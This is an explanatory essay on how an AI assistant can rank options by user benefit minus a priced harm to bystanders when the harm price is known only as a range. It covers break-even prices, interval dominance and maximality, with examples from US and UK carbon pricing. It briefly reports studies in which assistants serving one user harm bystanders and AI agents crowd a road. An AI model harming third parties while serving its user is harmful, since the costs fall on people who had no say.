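# Acting on a Range of Harm Prices Instead of a Single Number

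## Pricing harm to others, and stating the price as a range

An externality is a harm that an activity does to people who had no say in it and receive no compensation. Factory smoke is the classic case. The price of the factory's goods reflects what the owner pays for coal and wages, but not the harm that soot does to the people downwind. The economist Arthur Pigou argued in 1920 that a tax could correct this. Ideally, the tax rate equals the harm that one more unit of the activity does to others, which gives the owner a reason to take that harm into account.

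An AI assistant that books, buys or negotiates for a user can count such harms without a tax. It can estimate each option's value to the user and its harm to everyone else, multiply the harm by a price per unit, and subtract the result from the value. Often nobody can defend a single price, only a range, say $50 to $150 per unit of harm. The range is enough when the same option comes out best at every price in it. When one option is best at a low price and another at a high price, the assistant needs a further rule or has to ask someone.

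### One user, many bystanders

Research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, has mostly dealt with one system serving one person. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) objects that this "single-single" alignment leaves out harm to third parties. An assistant can do exactly what its user wants and still leave other people worse off.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager. The assistant may have no information about the colleagues who also want the rooms, and its objective does not include their lost flexibility. The paper tests this idea in simulated grid worlds with a user, a bystander and an assistant that can move boxes blocking people's paths. In the basic set-up, training rewarded the assistant for increasing the user's empowerment,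 meaning how much a person's own actions influence what happens next. Depending on the condition, the bystander ended up with less empowerment than under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random, in 27% to 96% of the generated worlds. These percentages don't estimate how often this would happen in real offices, because the worlds are artificial and the simulated bystander never adapts, but they do show that an assistant can harm others without malice or malfunction.

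Such harms can be tiny for each person but large in total. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 AI agents repeatedly choose between two identical roads. A trip takes 20 + 80n/N minutes, where n of the N commuters are on the same road. With 50 commuters, each one adds 1.6 minutes to every other trip on that road, a delay few drivers would notice. But when traffic splits evenly, each commuter delays 24 others by about 38 minutes in total, compared with 60 minutes for the commuter's own trip.

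Public offices may be seeing something similar. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 cases from 11 jurisdictions in which officials or reputable outside sources blame AI use for a surge in the number or complexity of requests. Most involve ordinary people who, in good faith, use a language model to draft a complaint or a court claim. Each of them benefits, often by gaining access to a service that was too complicated before. The harm falls on the staff who must read the letters (some submissions to German social courts ran past 4,000 pages) and on anyone whose own request has to wait.

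### The score

An assistant that takes bystanders into account can rank its options by

score = B − λH.

B is an option's benefit to the user, in dollars, and H is the harm it does to other people, in units of harm. The harm price λ (lambda) is the number of dollars the assistant subtracts from B for each unit of harm, so an option's score is B − λH. It converts harm into money much as a carbon price converts tonnes of emissions. At λ = 100, one more unit of harm is worth causing only if the user gains more than $100 from it. At λ = 0, harm to other people does not count. The assistant uses the harm price only to rank options, so nobody pays it as they would a tax, and the people harmed receive nothing.

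The form has precedents. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, proposed maximising U − λh, where U is the user's utility and h is the harm an action does compared with some default action. Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% and has no effect on the rest, while another cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way 80% survive, but the second treatment kills some patients who would have recovered on their own (10% of all patients), and only the harm term separates the two. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly subtracts a penalty parameter times a harm rate from an outcome, again measuring harm relative to a reference action.

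In the formula from Richens and colleagues, the harm falls on the user and U already includes it once, so their agent trades harm against benefit at a rate of 1 + λ. In B − λH, the harm falls on other people and B leaves it out, so the rate is λ, and a price of zero means complete indifference to that harm. Both formulas need a baseline, because "harm" is unclear until someone specifies what would have happened otherwise.

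### Why one price is hard to defend

Pigou's rule sets λ equal to the cost that one more unit imposes on others. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, accept that target but list reasons it is hard to measure. The electricity and water that data centres use for AI are hard to separate from what they use for other computing, and the local damage depends on the state of the grid and the water supply. A loss of privacy is hard to value and often stays hidden until someone misuses the data. The harm from misinformation is spread over so many people that it is difficult to trace to particular outputs, and the probabilities of catastrophic risks are speculative. If a tax rate or an assistant's harm price is based on a poor proxy, it can be too low, which lets the harm continue, or too high, which discourages useful activity.

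Once a system can act, attributing harm is another obstacle to pricing it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that places a harmful purchase order. Several things contributed to the harm: the vendor's web page, the retrieval step that let the page in, the model that followed it, the agent's authority to place orders, and the review cycle that let the order repeat. Without a record of all these steps, it is unclear how much of the harm came from the agent's own choice.

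Even with a perfect record, an assistant could not look up a fixed harm for an act such as "take Road A", because the harm can depend on what everyone else is doing. In the road game, where the formula is known exactly, taking a road adds a total of 38 minutes to the travel time of the other drivers on it when traffic splits evenly, but 74 minutes when 47 of the 50 commuters are on it. Ezaki and colleagues produced roughly the second situation by adding one sentence to a routing tip, warning that other drivers would probably follow it too. Nearly all the agents crowded onto one road, and average travel time rose from 64 to 95 minutes. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) makes the general point that each system optimises against surroundings that other systems are changing at the same time.

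Field data also don't let us estimate how much one more AI-drafted complaint harms other people. Schmitz and colleagues say their 84 cases support no causal or quantitative claim about AI's effect. Many things drive demand for public services, and some of the request counts began to climb before ChatGPT existed.

Much of this uncertainty is about H, the amount of harm, and only part of it is about λ, the value of a unit of harm. The distinction does not matter if the harm estimates for all options are wrong by the same unknown factor k, because λ(kH) = (kλ)H and the error can be treated as uncertainty about the price. For example, if the price is $100 and the true harm is between half and one and a half times the estimate, the assistant is in the same position as one with exact harm figures and a price between $50 and $150. Errors that differ from option to option cannot be treated as uncertainty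 about a single price.

The price range includes every price from the lowest defensible harm price to the highest. It may express ignorance of the right price, unsettled values, or disagreement between people. More thought does not necessarily narrow it. Weirich points out in *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities* that a utility can be imprecise because a person lacks the relevant experience, which reflection cannot replace.

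### A trip with four options

In an invented example used throughout, a traveller asks an assistant to arrange a trip, and the price of harm ranges from $50 to $150 per unit. A unit can be any fixed amount of noise, pollution or lost time that the trip causes other people. B and H are taken as known, so only the price, λ, is uncertain.

The assistant has found four options. Slow is the baseline, with B = 0 and H = 0. Fast is worth $1,000 more to the traveller than Slow and does 10 units of harm. Mixed uses Fast for part of the route and Slow for the rest, with a benefit of $400 and 5 units of harm. Fast-with-fee is the same journey as Fast, but the seller charges an extra $50, so the benefit drops to $950 while the harm stays at 10 units.

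| Option | B | H | Score at λ = 50 | Score at λ = 100 | Score at λ = 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1000 | 10 | 500 | 0 | −500 |
| Mixed | 400 | 5 | 150 | −100 | −350 |
| Slow | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fast-with-fee | 950 | 10 | 450 | −50 | −550 |

At $50, Fast scores highest by a wide margin. At $100, Fast and Slow have equal scores. At $150, Slow scores highest because every other option has dropped below zero. The choice is unsettled because different prices in the range favour different options. A negative score means that the priced harm to others exceeds the traveller's gain over Slow, not that the traveller loses money.

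The harm figure determines how fast a score falls as the price λ rises. Each $1 increase in the price lowers Fast's score by $10 and Mixed's by $5, and leaves Slow's unchanged, so every score is a straight line when plotted against λ.

### Prices as possible states

*Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) describes the standard set-up for choices whose payoff depends on something unknown. Each decision yields a gain that varies with the state of the world, and the decision does not affect which state is the true one. The trip fits this set-up if each price between $50 and $150 counts as a possible state and the score counts as the gain, since booking Fast does not change which price is right. Treating prices as states is only a formal device, and it works even if there is no hidden fact about the right price.

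The usual advice is to put a probability distribution on the states and choose the option with the highest expected gain. Troffaes uses a coin toss to show why this can fail. We know only that the chance of heads is between 28% and 70%. One bet pays 4 only on tails, another pays 4 only on heads, and a third pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails. The bet on tails is best if the chance of heads is below 40%, the third bet is best between 40% and two thirds, and the bet on heads is best above two thirds. The example includes three other bets, but they are never best. Someone who insists on a single probability has to pick it arbitrarily, and which bet they choose then depends on that pick.

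A credal set is a set of probability distributions used when the evidence does not determine a single one, which avoids having to pick one arbitrarily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares it to a committee in which each member holds one definite opinion. Every option then has a set of expected values, one from each member.

For the coin, the committee consists of everyone who gives heads a probability from 28% to 70%. The committee for the trip is much larger, because someone who states a price range claims only that the true price lies within it, not that the middle is likelier than the ends. The credal set contains every distribution over prices from $50 to $150, including one that puts all its weight on $50, one that puts it all on $150, and one that spreads it evenly. Troffaes treats the set of all distributions over the possible states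 as the case of complete ignorance. At the other extreme, a set with only one member gives ordinary expected utility.

A committee of that size sounds unmanageable, but the straight lines make it simple. Take any distribution over prices and let m be its mean. B and H do not vary with the price, so

E[B − λH] = B − E[λ]H = B − mH,

where E stands for the expected value. The expected score of every option equals its score at the mean price, and the ranking is the same too. Suppose someone gives a 90% chance to a price of $50 and a 10% chance to $150. The mean is $60. The expected score of Fast is 0.9 × 500 + 0.1 × (−500) = 400, which is also 1000 − 60 × 10. How the probability spreads around the mean makes no difference.

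Every distribution on the range has a mean inside the range, and every price in the range is the mean of some distribution, such as the one that puts all its probability on that price. So checking an option against the whole credal set is equivalent to checking it against each price from $50 to $150. Anyone who commits to one distribution has also, in effect, committed to one price. For example, an even chance of $50 or $150 and a uniform distribution over the whole range both have a mean of $100, the price at which Fast and Slow tie.

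The shortcut works only if H stays fixed while λ varies. If harm is also uncertain, and tends to be larger when its price is higher, multiplying the mean price by the mean harm understates the expected priced harm. For example, suppose the price is equally likely to be $50 or $150, and Fast does 5 units of harm in the first case and 15 in the second. The mean price is still $100 and the mean harm 10 units, but the expected priced harm is $1,250 instead of $1,000. Fast's expected score is then −250, so it no longer ties with Slow.

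## The break-even price: when a range settles the choice

The break-even price is the harm price at which two options have equal scores. To find it, call the more harmful option 1 and the less harmful one 2, and set their scores equal:

B₁ − λH₁ = B₂ − λH₂.

Solving for λ gives the break-even price, written λ*:

λ* = (B₁ − B₂) / (H₁ − H₂).

It is the user's extra benefit per extra unit of harm to other people. For Fast and Slow, it is 1000/10 = $100.

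The more harmful option scores higher at prices below λ*, and the less harmful option scores higher at prices above it. If λ* is below the whole price range, the less harmful option wins at every price in the range. If λ* is above the whole range, the more harmful option wins at every price. If λ* is inside the range, the range does not settle the choice. The table shows these cases by varying how much Fast is worth to the traveller. Fast's harm stays at 10 units, the price range stays at $50 to $150, and Slow always scores zero.

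| Benefit of Fast | Break-even price | Fast's score at λ = 50 | Fast's score at λ = 150 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | $40 | −100 | −1,100 | Slow wins throughout |
| $1,000 | $100 | 500 | −500 | Unsettled |
| $2,000 | $200 | 1,500 | 500 | Fast wins throughout |

The assistant only has to check the two ends of the range. Each option's score changes linearly with the harm price, so the difference between two options' scores can change sign only once. An option that wins at both $50 and $150 therefore wins at every price in between.

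Some pairs have no break-even price. Fast and Fast-with-fee do the same harm, so the price cancels out and Fast wins by $50 whatever the range. If the less harmful option is also better for the user, the formula gives a negative number, and that option wins at every price from zero up.

The break-even price depends only on the two options, so the assistant can work it out before anyone has agreed on a range. The remaining question is whether a unit of harm should be priced above or below $100, which is easier to answer than what its exact price should be. Two people who set the price at $110 and $150 would both prefer Slow to Fast.

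With more than two options, each pair has its own break-even price. The price is $120 for Fast and Mixed (600/5), $80 for Mixed and Slow (400/5), and $100 for Fast and Slow. All three are inside the range, so the range doesn't settle any of these comparisons.

### How much the width matters

A wider range catches more break-even prices and so leaves more choices unsettled. How many more depends on how break-even prices are spread over the choices an assistant meets. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that they are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from $1 to $10,000, so that as many fall between $1 and $10 as between $10 and $100. The unsettled share is then

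log(highest price / lowest price) / log(10,000).

A range of $50 to $150 leaves about 12% of choices unsettled, and a range of $10 to $1,000 leaves half. Only the ratio of the two ends matters in this illustration, so $500 to $1,500 also leaves about 12%. Doubling the ratio adds about 7.5 percentage points to the unsettled share.

These shares depend heavily on how break-even prices are spread. If they were spread evenly in plain dollars from $1 to $10,000, the same two ranges would leave only 1% and 10% of choices unsettled. The share could also be much higher than 12%, for example if the assistant has already ruled out the obviously bad options and only close calls remain.

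Setting the lower end of the range at zero needs particular care. At a price of zero, the option with the larger benefit wins. A range that includes zero therefore can't settle a choice in favour of the less harmful option if that option gives the user even slightly less benefit, however high the top of the range is. Raising the bottom to even a few dollars helps, because the range can then favour the less harmful option throughout when the difference in benefit is very small.

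### Several harms at once

A trip can cause both noise and pollution, and each may need its own price range. With two harms the score becomes

B − λ₁H₁ − λ₂H₂,

where the subscripts now stand for the two kinds of harm. Suppose an option does one unit of the first harm, priced at $20 to $60, and half a unit of the second, priced at $50 to $150. The priced harm is lowest when both prices are at their lowest, 20 + 25 = $45, and highest when both are at their highest, 60 + 75 = $135. If the option is worth $100 more to the user than a harmless alternative, the choice is unsettled. A benefit of $40 would settle it against the option, and a benefit of $150 would settle it in favour.

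The assistant only needs to check combinations of the lowest and highest prices, because the score changes linearly with each price when the others are held fixed. There are 2ⁿ such combinations for n harms, but it needs at most two of them. To find the largest net cost of choosing one option over another, the assistant uses the highest price for every harm the option adds and the lowest price for every harm it avoids. To find the smallest net cost, it does the reverse.

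For example, suppose an option adds one unit of the first harm but prevents half a unit of the second. Its net cost to other people ranges from 20 − 75 = −$55, a net gain, to 60 − 25 = $35. An extra benefit of $40 to the user settles the choice in the option's favour, while one of $20 leaves it unsettled.

This method treats every combination of prices as defensible, which may be too cautious. In the earlier example of an option that does both harms, people who put a high price on the first harm might put a low price on the second, so that the only defensible pairs are $60 with $50, $20 with $150, and mixtures of the two. The priced harm would then range from 60 + 25 = $85 to 20 + 75 = $95, and a benefit of $100 would settle the choice. The two separate ranges left it unsettled only because they allowed pairs that nobody holds, such as $60 with $150.

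### When the amount of harm is uncertain too

If the assistant has a reliable probability distribution for the harm, and the harm is unrelated to its price, it can put the expected harm into the formula and proceed as before. Without such a distribution, it needs a range for the harm as well.

Suppose Fast does between 5 and 15 units more harm than Slow. The break-even price then ranges from $1,000/15 = $67 to $1,000/5 = $200. If the harm were known to be 10 units, Fast would win at every price in the range if it was worth more than $1,500 to the traveller, and Slow would win at every price if Fast was worth less than $500. With the harm uncertain, the choice is settled only if Fast is worth more than 15 × $150 = $2,250 or less than 5 × $50 = $250. The two uncertainties multiply, so a threefold range of prices and a threefold range of harm make a ninefold range of priced harm. In the logarithmic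 illustration, with break-even prices calculated from the middle estimate of 10 units, the unsettled share rises from 12% to 24%.

The choice depends on the difference in harm between two options, which can be much less uncertain than the harm of either one. Fast and Fast-with-fee do exactly the same amount of harm, so Fast is better by $50 even if nobody knows whether that amount is 5 units or 15.

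### Carbon: governments with several prices

Governments have faced the same problem for years with the social cost of carbon, a harm price that puts a money value on the damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Estimates of it vary enormously, partly because they use different discount rates. The discount rate is the percentage by which future harm counts for less with each year of delay, and it matters here because much of the damage from a tonne emitted today lies decades or centuries ahead.

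US agencies did not value carbon in their cost-benefit analyses before 2008, and for the next two years each used its own figures. A working group from across the government then settled on four values. Greenstone, Kopits and Wolverton, who took part, describe them in *Estimating the Social Cost of Carbon for Use in U.S. Federal Rulemakings* (2011). For emissions in 2010, the values were $5, $21, $35 and $65 per tonne. The first three are averages over three climate-economy models and five scenarios, at discount rates of 5%, 3% and 2.5%. The $65 figure is the 95th percentile at 3% and represents the chance that warming does much more damage than expected. Agencies were to treat $21 as the central value and repeat the analysis at the other three.

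A hypothetical regulation costs $300 million more than its other benefits are worth and avoids 10 million tonnes of emissions, so its break-even price is $30 per tonne. It fails at $5 and $21 and passes at $35 and $65, so the four values don't settle the choice, though using only the central value would mean rejecting it. The range would settle the choice if the break-even price were $3, since the regulation would pass at all four values, or $100, since it would fail at all four.

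In Britain, Downing, Anthoff and colleagues (2005), in *Social Cost of Carbon*, reported to the environment ministry that estimates ran from zero to over £1,000 per tonne of carbon. (A tonne of carbon makes about 3.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so prices per tonne of carbon are higher than prices per tonne of carbon dioxide.) They did not think the evidence could support a confident central estimate, and they found an upper benchmark hard to derive, but they considered £35 a reasonable lower benchmark for policy aimed at avoiding dangerous climate change. Anyone who accepts £35 as the bottom of the range can approve every measure that costs less than £35 per tonne of carbon avoided without knowing where the top is.

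British guidance later moved to three values. The government's 2021 figures for policy appraisal put a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted that year at £245, with a low of £122 and a high of £367. These figures are based on the cost of meeting the country's emission targets, not on an estimate of the damage. The high value is three times the low one, as in the trip example. The highest of the American values of 2010 is 13 times the lowest, which would leave about 28% of choices unsettled in the logarithmic illustration.

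### A wide range is not zero

In 2006 NHTSA, the US agency that sets fuel economy standards, issued new standards for light trucks. It raised the standard until the cost of a further increase would have equalled the benefit, but it did not count lower carbon emissions as a benefit. NHTSA argued that published estimates varied too widely to support any value for carbon, and that nobody had reliably shown that counting carbon and the other unpriced effects would change the standard.

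The Ninth Circuit's *Center for Biological Diversity v. NHTSA* (2008) rejected both arguments. The federal appeals court accepted that the record contained a range of values, but held that the value of cutting emissions was "certainly not zero". NHTSA's lawyer had conceded that the range began at $3 per ton of carbon. The agency insisted that it had assigned carbon no value rather than a value of zero, but the judges saw no difference. They also noted that NHTSA had put dollar figures on other uncertain effects, such as noise, congestion and energy security.

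NHTSA also argued, in effect, that the choice was settled because the same standard would come out best whatever carbon was worth. If that were true, it would have been a good reason not to argue about the price. But the Union of Concerned Scientists had calculated that pricing carbon at $50 per ton, or $13.60 per ton of carbon dioxide, could raise the 2011 targets by 0.4 to 1.1 miles per gallon. The court considered this significant because the standards rose by only 1.5 miles per gallon between 2008 and 2011. It sent the rule back and told NHTSA to include a price, but did not pick one itself.

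A range of prices rarely settles a choice like this in the strict sense. A fuel economy standard can take any value on a continuous scale, and if the agency stops where the next increase would cost as much as it gains, a higher carbon price changes where it stops. A range of prices therefore gives a range of best standards, and the practical question is how far apart they are.

NHTSA had chosen to set the standard by weighing costs against benefits, and the judges objected that it had then left out a major benefit. They did not hold that every agency must put a price on carbon in every decision.

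### Where a higher price stops mattering

A higher price stops changing the best policy once there is nothing left to cut. In *Climate Risks and Carbon Prices*, Ackerman and Stanton reran one of the three models behind the American figures with a lower and a higher setting for each of four disputed assumptions: how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, the damage from modest warming, the damage from extreme warming, and the discount rate. The 16 combinations gave values from $28 to $893 per tonne for 2010, and the highest value for 2050 exceeded $1,500.

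They compared these with scenarios that eliminate emissions about as fast as seems technically possible, where costs typically reach $150 to $500 per tonne by 2050. If the damage from a tonne is greater than that, the best policy is to cut as fast as possible, and doubling the damage figure doesn't change the policy. They argue that the exact price then no longer matters, and that economists should work out the cheapest way to make the cuts.

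The last and most expensive cut has the highest break-even price, so a range entirely above that price settles the whole policy, however wide the range is. But Ackerman and Stanton's range is not entirely above it. With the model's original damage estimates and a 3% discount rate, the 2050 value is $64, or $123 if the climate is unusually sensitive, and both are below $150. They still recommend the fastest possible cuts as long as there is a credible risk that the true value is higher, and they compare this to buying insurance. That may be wise, but it is an extra rule for acting when the range does not settle the choice. Someone who thinks $64 is the right price could accept all their calculations and still prefer slower cuts.

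The point about a ceiling also does not apply to every smaller decision. Prices of $600 and $900 per tonne may support the same global policy, but only the $900 price justifies a single project that cuts emissions at $700 per tonne.

### American practice since 2025

The federal government has since abandoned its policy of keeping a uniform carbon price. Jeffrey Clark, then the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, ended it in a May 2025 memo, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark, 2025). This revoked the Biden administration's figure of $190 per ton, according to *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon* (Chemnick, 2025). Clark told agencies to consider greenhouse gases only as far as a statute plainly requires. Even agencies that have to count emissions should not put a dollar value on them, he wrote, because the uncertainties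 are "too great". He listed eight, including future economic growth, future technology, the discount rate, and whether human emissions are changing the climate at all.

Clark worried that highly uncertain dollar figures would distort decisions when compared with more certain costs. A single central value can hide how wide the range is. But leaving carbon out of a sum of dollar costs and benefits has the same effect as pricing it at zero, which the Ninth Circuit objected to in 2008. Under the memo, if appeals court precedents require agencies to price emissions, agencies are to consult the Justice Department about "nonacquiescence", the practice of declining to follow such a precedent in other cases.

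Break-even analysis lets an agency use the tonnes without choosing a price. Circular A-4, the White House's 2003 guidance on regulatory analysis, recommends it when an agency cannot put a value on an important effect. The agency works out how small the unvalued benefits could be before the rule's net benefits fall to zero, then judges whether they are likely to be larger. Clark's memo names the same circular as the standard for the few carbon estimates that a statute may still require. An agency that counts tonnes but refuses to price them can still do the calculation by dividing the rule's remaining net cost by the tonnes avoided.

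In February 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) went further than dropping the price. It concluded in a final rule that it has no authority under the main vehicle provision of the Clean Air Act to regulate greenhouse gases in response to climate change. When an agency has no power to act on a harm, the harm's price doesn't affect the decision.

Two power-plant rules show how much the missing price can matter. The first limits mercury and other toxic pollutants. EPA tightened these limits in 2024 and returned them to their earlier level in 2026. The benefits chapter of EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Final Repeal of Amendments* (2026) has sections on toxic pollutants, ozone and fine particles, but none on climate. Inside Climate News' *Without Weighing Costs to Public Health, EPA Rolls Back Air Pollution Standards* gives the agency's 2024 estimates for the tighter limits: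 $300 million in health benefits, $130 million in climate benefits and $860 million in costs. Without the climate benefits, costs exceed benefits by $560 million. To close that gap, the carbon price would have to be more than four times what EPA used in 2024. On these figures, costs exceed benefits whether the price is zero or the one EPA used. EPA still adopted the tighter limits in 2024, so it must have given weight to something outside these dollar totals.

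The second rule limited carbon emissions from power plants, and here the carbon price doesn't affect the choice for the opposite reason. Resources for the Future's *Hidden Costs of Repealing EPA's Carbon Pollution Standards for Power Plants* estimates that repeal has a net cost of $128.9 billion through 2050 in its central case, counting only health effects and the power sector's finances. Repeal also increases climate damage, which, as Resources for the Future notes, adds to that cost. If the health estimates are right, keeping the standards is therefore better at a carbon price of zero and better still at any higher price. EPA repealed most of the standards on 14 September 2026 (Danish, Fleming and Schultz 2026, *EPA Rollback Puts Power Plant GHG Rules In Flux*). Anyone defending that decision on costs and benefits would have to dispute the health or power-sector figures.

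## Interval dominance and maximality: ruling options out by comparison

A range of harm prices can rule out some options even when it doesn't settle the choice. At any harm price between $50 and $150, Fast is better than Fast-with-fee, because it does the same harm and leaves the traveller $50 better off. An assistant can therefore rule out Fast-with-fee without learning more about the price.

Interval dominance and maximality both rule out options by comparing them with one another. An option's survival under such a rule is only a weak reason to choose it. Bradley, in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*, gives the example of a rule that rejects every meat dish on a menu. The remaining dishes all pass, but some may still be much better than others.

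### Interval dominance

Interval dominance removes an option if its highest possible score is below another option's lowest. Write S for an option's score. With a credal set, the rule removes option a if there is an option b for which

min E[S_b] > max E[S_a],

where the minimum and the maximum are each taken over the whole credal set. Troffaes, who compared several such rules in 2007, cites a 2003 paper on diagnosing dementia by Zaffalon, Wesnes and Petrini for this one. Bradley traces it to the philosopher Henry Kyburg, who called it "Principle III", and it goes by the name "Global Dominance" in *Self-recommending decision theories for imprecise probabilities* (2022).

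With a price range, an option that does harm scores highest at the bottom price and lowest at the top price. For the trip, the rule therefore removes a if

B_a − 50H_a < B_b − 150H_b.

| Option | Lowest score (λ = 150) | Highest score (λ = 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | −500 | 500 |
| Mixed | −350 | 150 |
| Slow | 0 | 0 |
| Fast-with-fee | −550 | 450 |

The assistant only has to find the highest of the options' lowest scores and check whether each option can reach it. Here that score is Slow's zero. Every option can reach zero, so the rule removes nothing, not even Fast-with-fee. The rule would still keep Fast-with-fee if the seller raised the fee from $50 to $500. If Fast were the only alternative, the rule would keep Fast-with-fee at any fee up to $1,000.

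### The same price for every option

Interval dominance keeps Fast-with-fee because its best score, 450, is higher than Fast's worst, −500. But the best score uses a harm price of $50 and the worst uses $150. Both journeys do the same kind of harm, so the same price should apply to both. At any single price, Fast scores $50 higher than Fast-with-fee.

On a graph of score against price, the two options are parallel lines, with Fast always $50 higher. Interval dominance removes the lower option only if a horizontal line fits between the two, and these lines fall too steeply for that. The more harm both options do, the steeper the lines are and the larger the fee can be without the rule removing the lower option.

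Comparing scores at different prices makes sense when the options do different kinds of harm and the prices are unrelated. Suppose one journey causes only noise and another only pollution. The price of noise could be at the top of its range while the price of pollution is at the bottom. One journey's worst score can then occur together with the other's best, so if their score ranges overlap, either journey could be better. With a single harm price, the rule ignores the assistant's knowledge that the price is the same for both options.

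Troffaes avoids the problem by first removing any option for which another does at least as well in every state and better in at least one, and only then applying the rules. If each price counts as a state, this step removes Fast-with-fee and leaves Fast, Mixed and Slow. Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado (2019), in *Improving and Benchmarking of Algorithms for Decision Making with Lower Previsions*, define interval dominance without this step, so "interval dominance" can mean a rule that keeps three of the four trips or one that keeps all four.

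When the assistant knows only the range, interval dominance and maximality rule out no options beyond those the preliminary step removes. If an option's highest score is below another's lowest, it is worse than that other option at every price, so the preliminary step has already removed it.

### Moving the zero point

The trip example measures harm relative to Slow, which counts as zero. The assistant could equally well measure it relative to Fast. Mixed then does −5 units of harm and Slow does −10, meaning they spare other people 5 and 10 units.

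| Option | H, measured from Fast | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Mixed | −5 | 650 | 1,150 |
| Slow | −10 | 500 | 1,500 |
| Fast-with-fee | 0 | 950 | 950 |

Fast now has the best lowest score, 1,000. Fast-with-fee's highest score is below that, so plain interval dominance removes it, although nothing about the trip has changed.

Subtracting 10 from every H adds 10λ to every score, which is $500 at the bottom of the range and $1,500 at the top. At any one price, all options gain the same amount, so their order doesn't change. But the subtraction does affect a rule that compares a score at $50 with a score at $150, because the two scores gain different amounts.

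Interval dominance can become almost useless if harm is measured from a badly chosen zero. Suppose the assistant counts all the noise in the city, including 10,000 units that occur whatever the traveller does. Every option's score then varies by more than $1 million across the price range, so interval dominance would remove an option only if another were worth about $1 million more to the traveller.

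Wherever the zero point is set, interval dominance removes an option only if another option beats it at every price. The only harm from a badly placed zero is that the rule keeps some options it could have removed.

To test one option against the rest, it is best to set the zero of the harm scale at that option's own harm. The option's score then stays the same at every price, as Fast's does in the second table, so the option rules out exactly those it beats at every price. An assistant could set the zero at each option's harm in turn and remove every option that any of these tests rules out.

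The same weakness appears when the uncertainty is about probabilities. *Normal form backward induction for decision trees with coherent lower previsions* (2011) gives an example with an event whose chance is between 25% and 75%. Gamble X pays 1 for certain. Gamble Y pays 3.5 if the event happens and 1.5 if it doesn't, so its expected value is between 2 and 3, and interval dominance removes X. Now suppose a fair coin is tossed after the person chooses. On heads they get whichever of X or Y they chose. On tails they get a third gamble, which pays 4 if the event happens and nothing otherwise.

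The expected value is now between 1 and 2 for choosing X and between 1.5 and 3 for choosing Y. The intervals overlap, so the rule keeps both. But the choice matters only on heads, where Y pays more than X whether or not the event happens. The third gamble, like the city's background noise, is common to both options and should cancel out.

### Maximality

Maximality makes the common part cancel by looking at differences. It removes an option only if one other option scores better at every price in the range. For a credal set, it removes a if there is an option b for which

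min E[S_b − S_a] > 0.

The minimum now applies to the difference between the two scores, so both scores in each comparison come from the same distribution. The rule comes from Peter Walley's 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*. In Walley's theory, the lowest expected value of a gamble is the most a person should be willing to pay for it. If the minimum above is positive, the person would pay something to swap a for b, which is a good reason not to choose a.

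For a price range, the difference is

S_b − S_a = (B_b − B_a) − λ(H_b − H_a).

Moving the zero point shifts both harms by the same amount, so it does not change this difference. As with break-even prices, checking the two ends of the range is enough. Testing against every distribution over the range gives the same result, because each distribution is equivalent to a single price.

| Difference | At λ = 50 | At λ = 150 | Result |
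|---|---|---|---|
| Fast − Fast-with-fee | 50 | 50 | Remove Fast-with-fee |
| Fast − Mixed | 350 | −150 | Keep both |
| Fast − Slow | 500 | −500 | Keep both |
| Mixed − Slow | 150 | −350 | Keep both |

Maximality keeps Fast, Mixed and Slow. It keeps Mixed because no single option beats it at every price. E-admissibility would rule Mixed out because it is not the best of the three at any price.

Maximality removes an option if another beats it at every price in the range, which means no break-even price between the two falls inside the range. If one option beats all the others across the range, maximality leaves only that option, but interval dominance may keep others as well. Suppose the range is only $50 to $90. Fast then beats Slow, Mixed and Fast-with-fee at every price, so maximality leaves only Fast. Interval dominance compares the highest score of each other option with Fast's lowest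 score, which is 100. It removes Slow but keeps Mixed, which reaches 150, and Fast-with-fee, which reaches 450.

Maximality removes everything that interval dominance removes. Troffaes proves this from the inequality

min E[S_b] − max E[S_a] ≤ min E[S_b − S_a].

If the left side is positive, the right side must be too. For Fast and Fast-with-fee, the left side is −500 − 450 = −950 and the right side is 50, so only maximality removes Fast-with-fee.

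### When something is known about the probabilities

Troffaes's preliminary step makes the two rules agree when the assistant has only a price range. They can still differ when it knows something about how likely the states are, as in his example of a coin whose chance of heads is between 28% and 70%. Three of the bets on that coin are never best.

| Bet | Pays on heads | Pays on tails | Lowest expected value | Highest expected value |
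|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | 4.10 | −0.30 | 0.93 | 2.78 |
| Sure thing | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| Tails with consolation | 0.50 | 3.00 | 1.25 | 2.30 |

The names are invented. None of the six bets has a lowest expected value above the sure thing's 2.35. Interval dominance therefore removes the tails bet with a consolation prize, because its expected value is always below 2.35, and keeps the long shot.

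Maximality also removes the long shot. The plain heads bet, which pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails, has a higher expected value whenever the chance of heads is below 75%, and here it is at most 70%. The preliminary step does not remove it, because the long shot pays slightly more if the coin lands heads.

The same thing happens in the trip example if the right price could be anywhere from $50 to $150, but the assistant learns that every defensible distribution over prices has a mean of $90 or less. Mixed beats Fast at $150 and Slow at $50, so it passes the preliminary step. Its expected score can be as high as 150, which is above Fast's lowest expected score of 100, so it also passes interval dominance. But Fast beats Mixed at every mean price below $120, so maximality rules Mixed out.

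### Is maximality strict enough?

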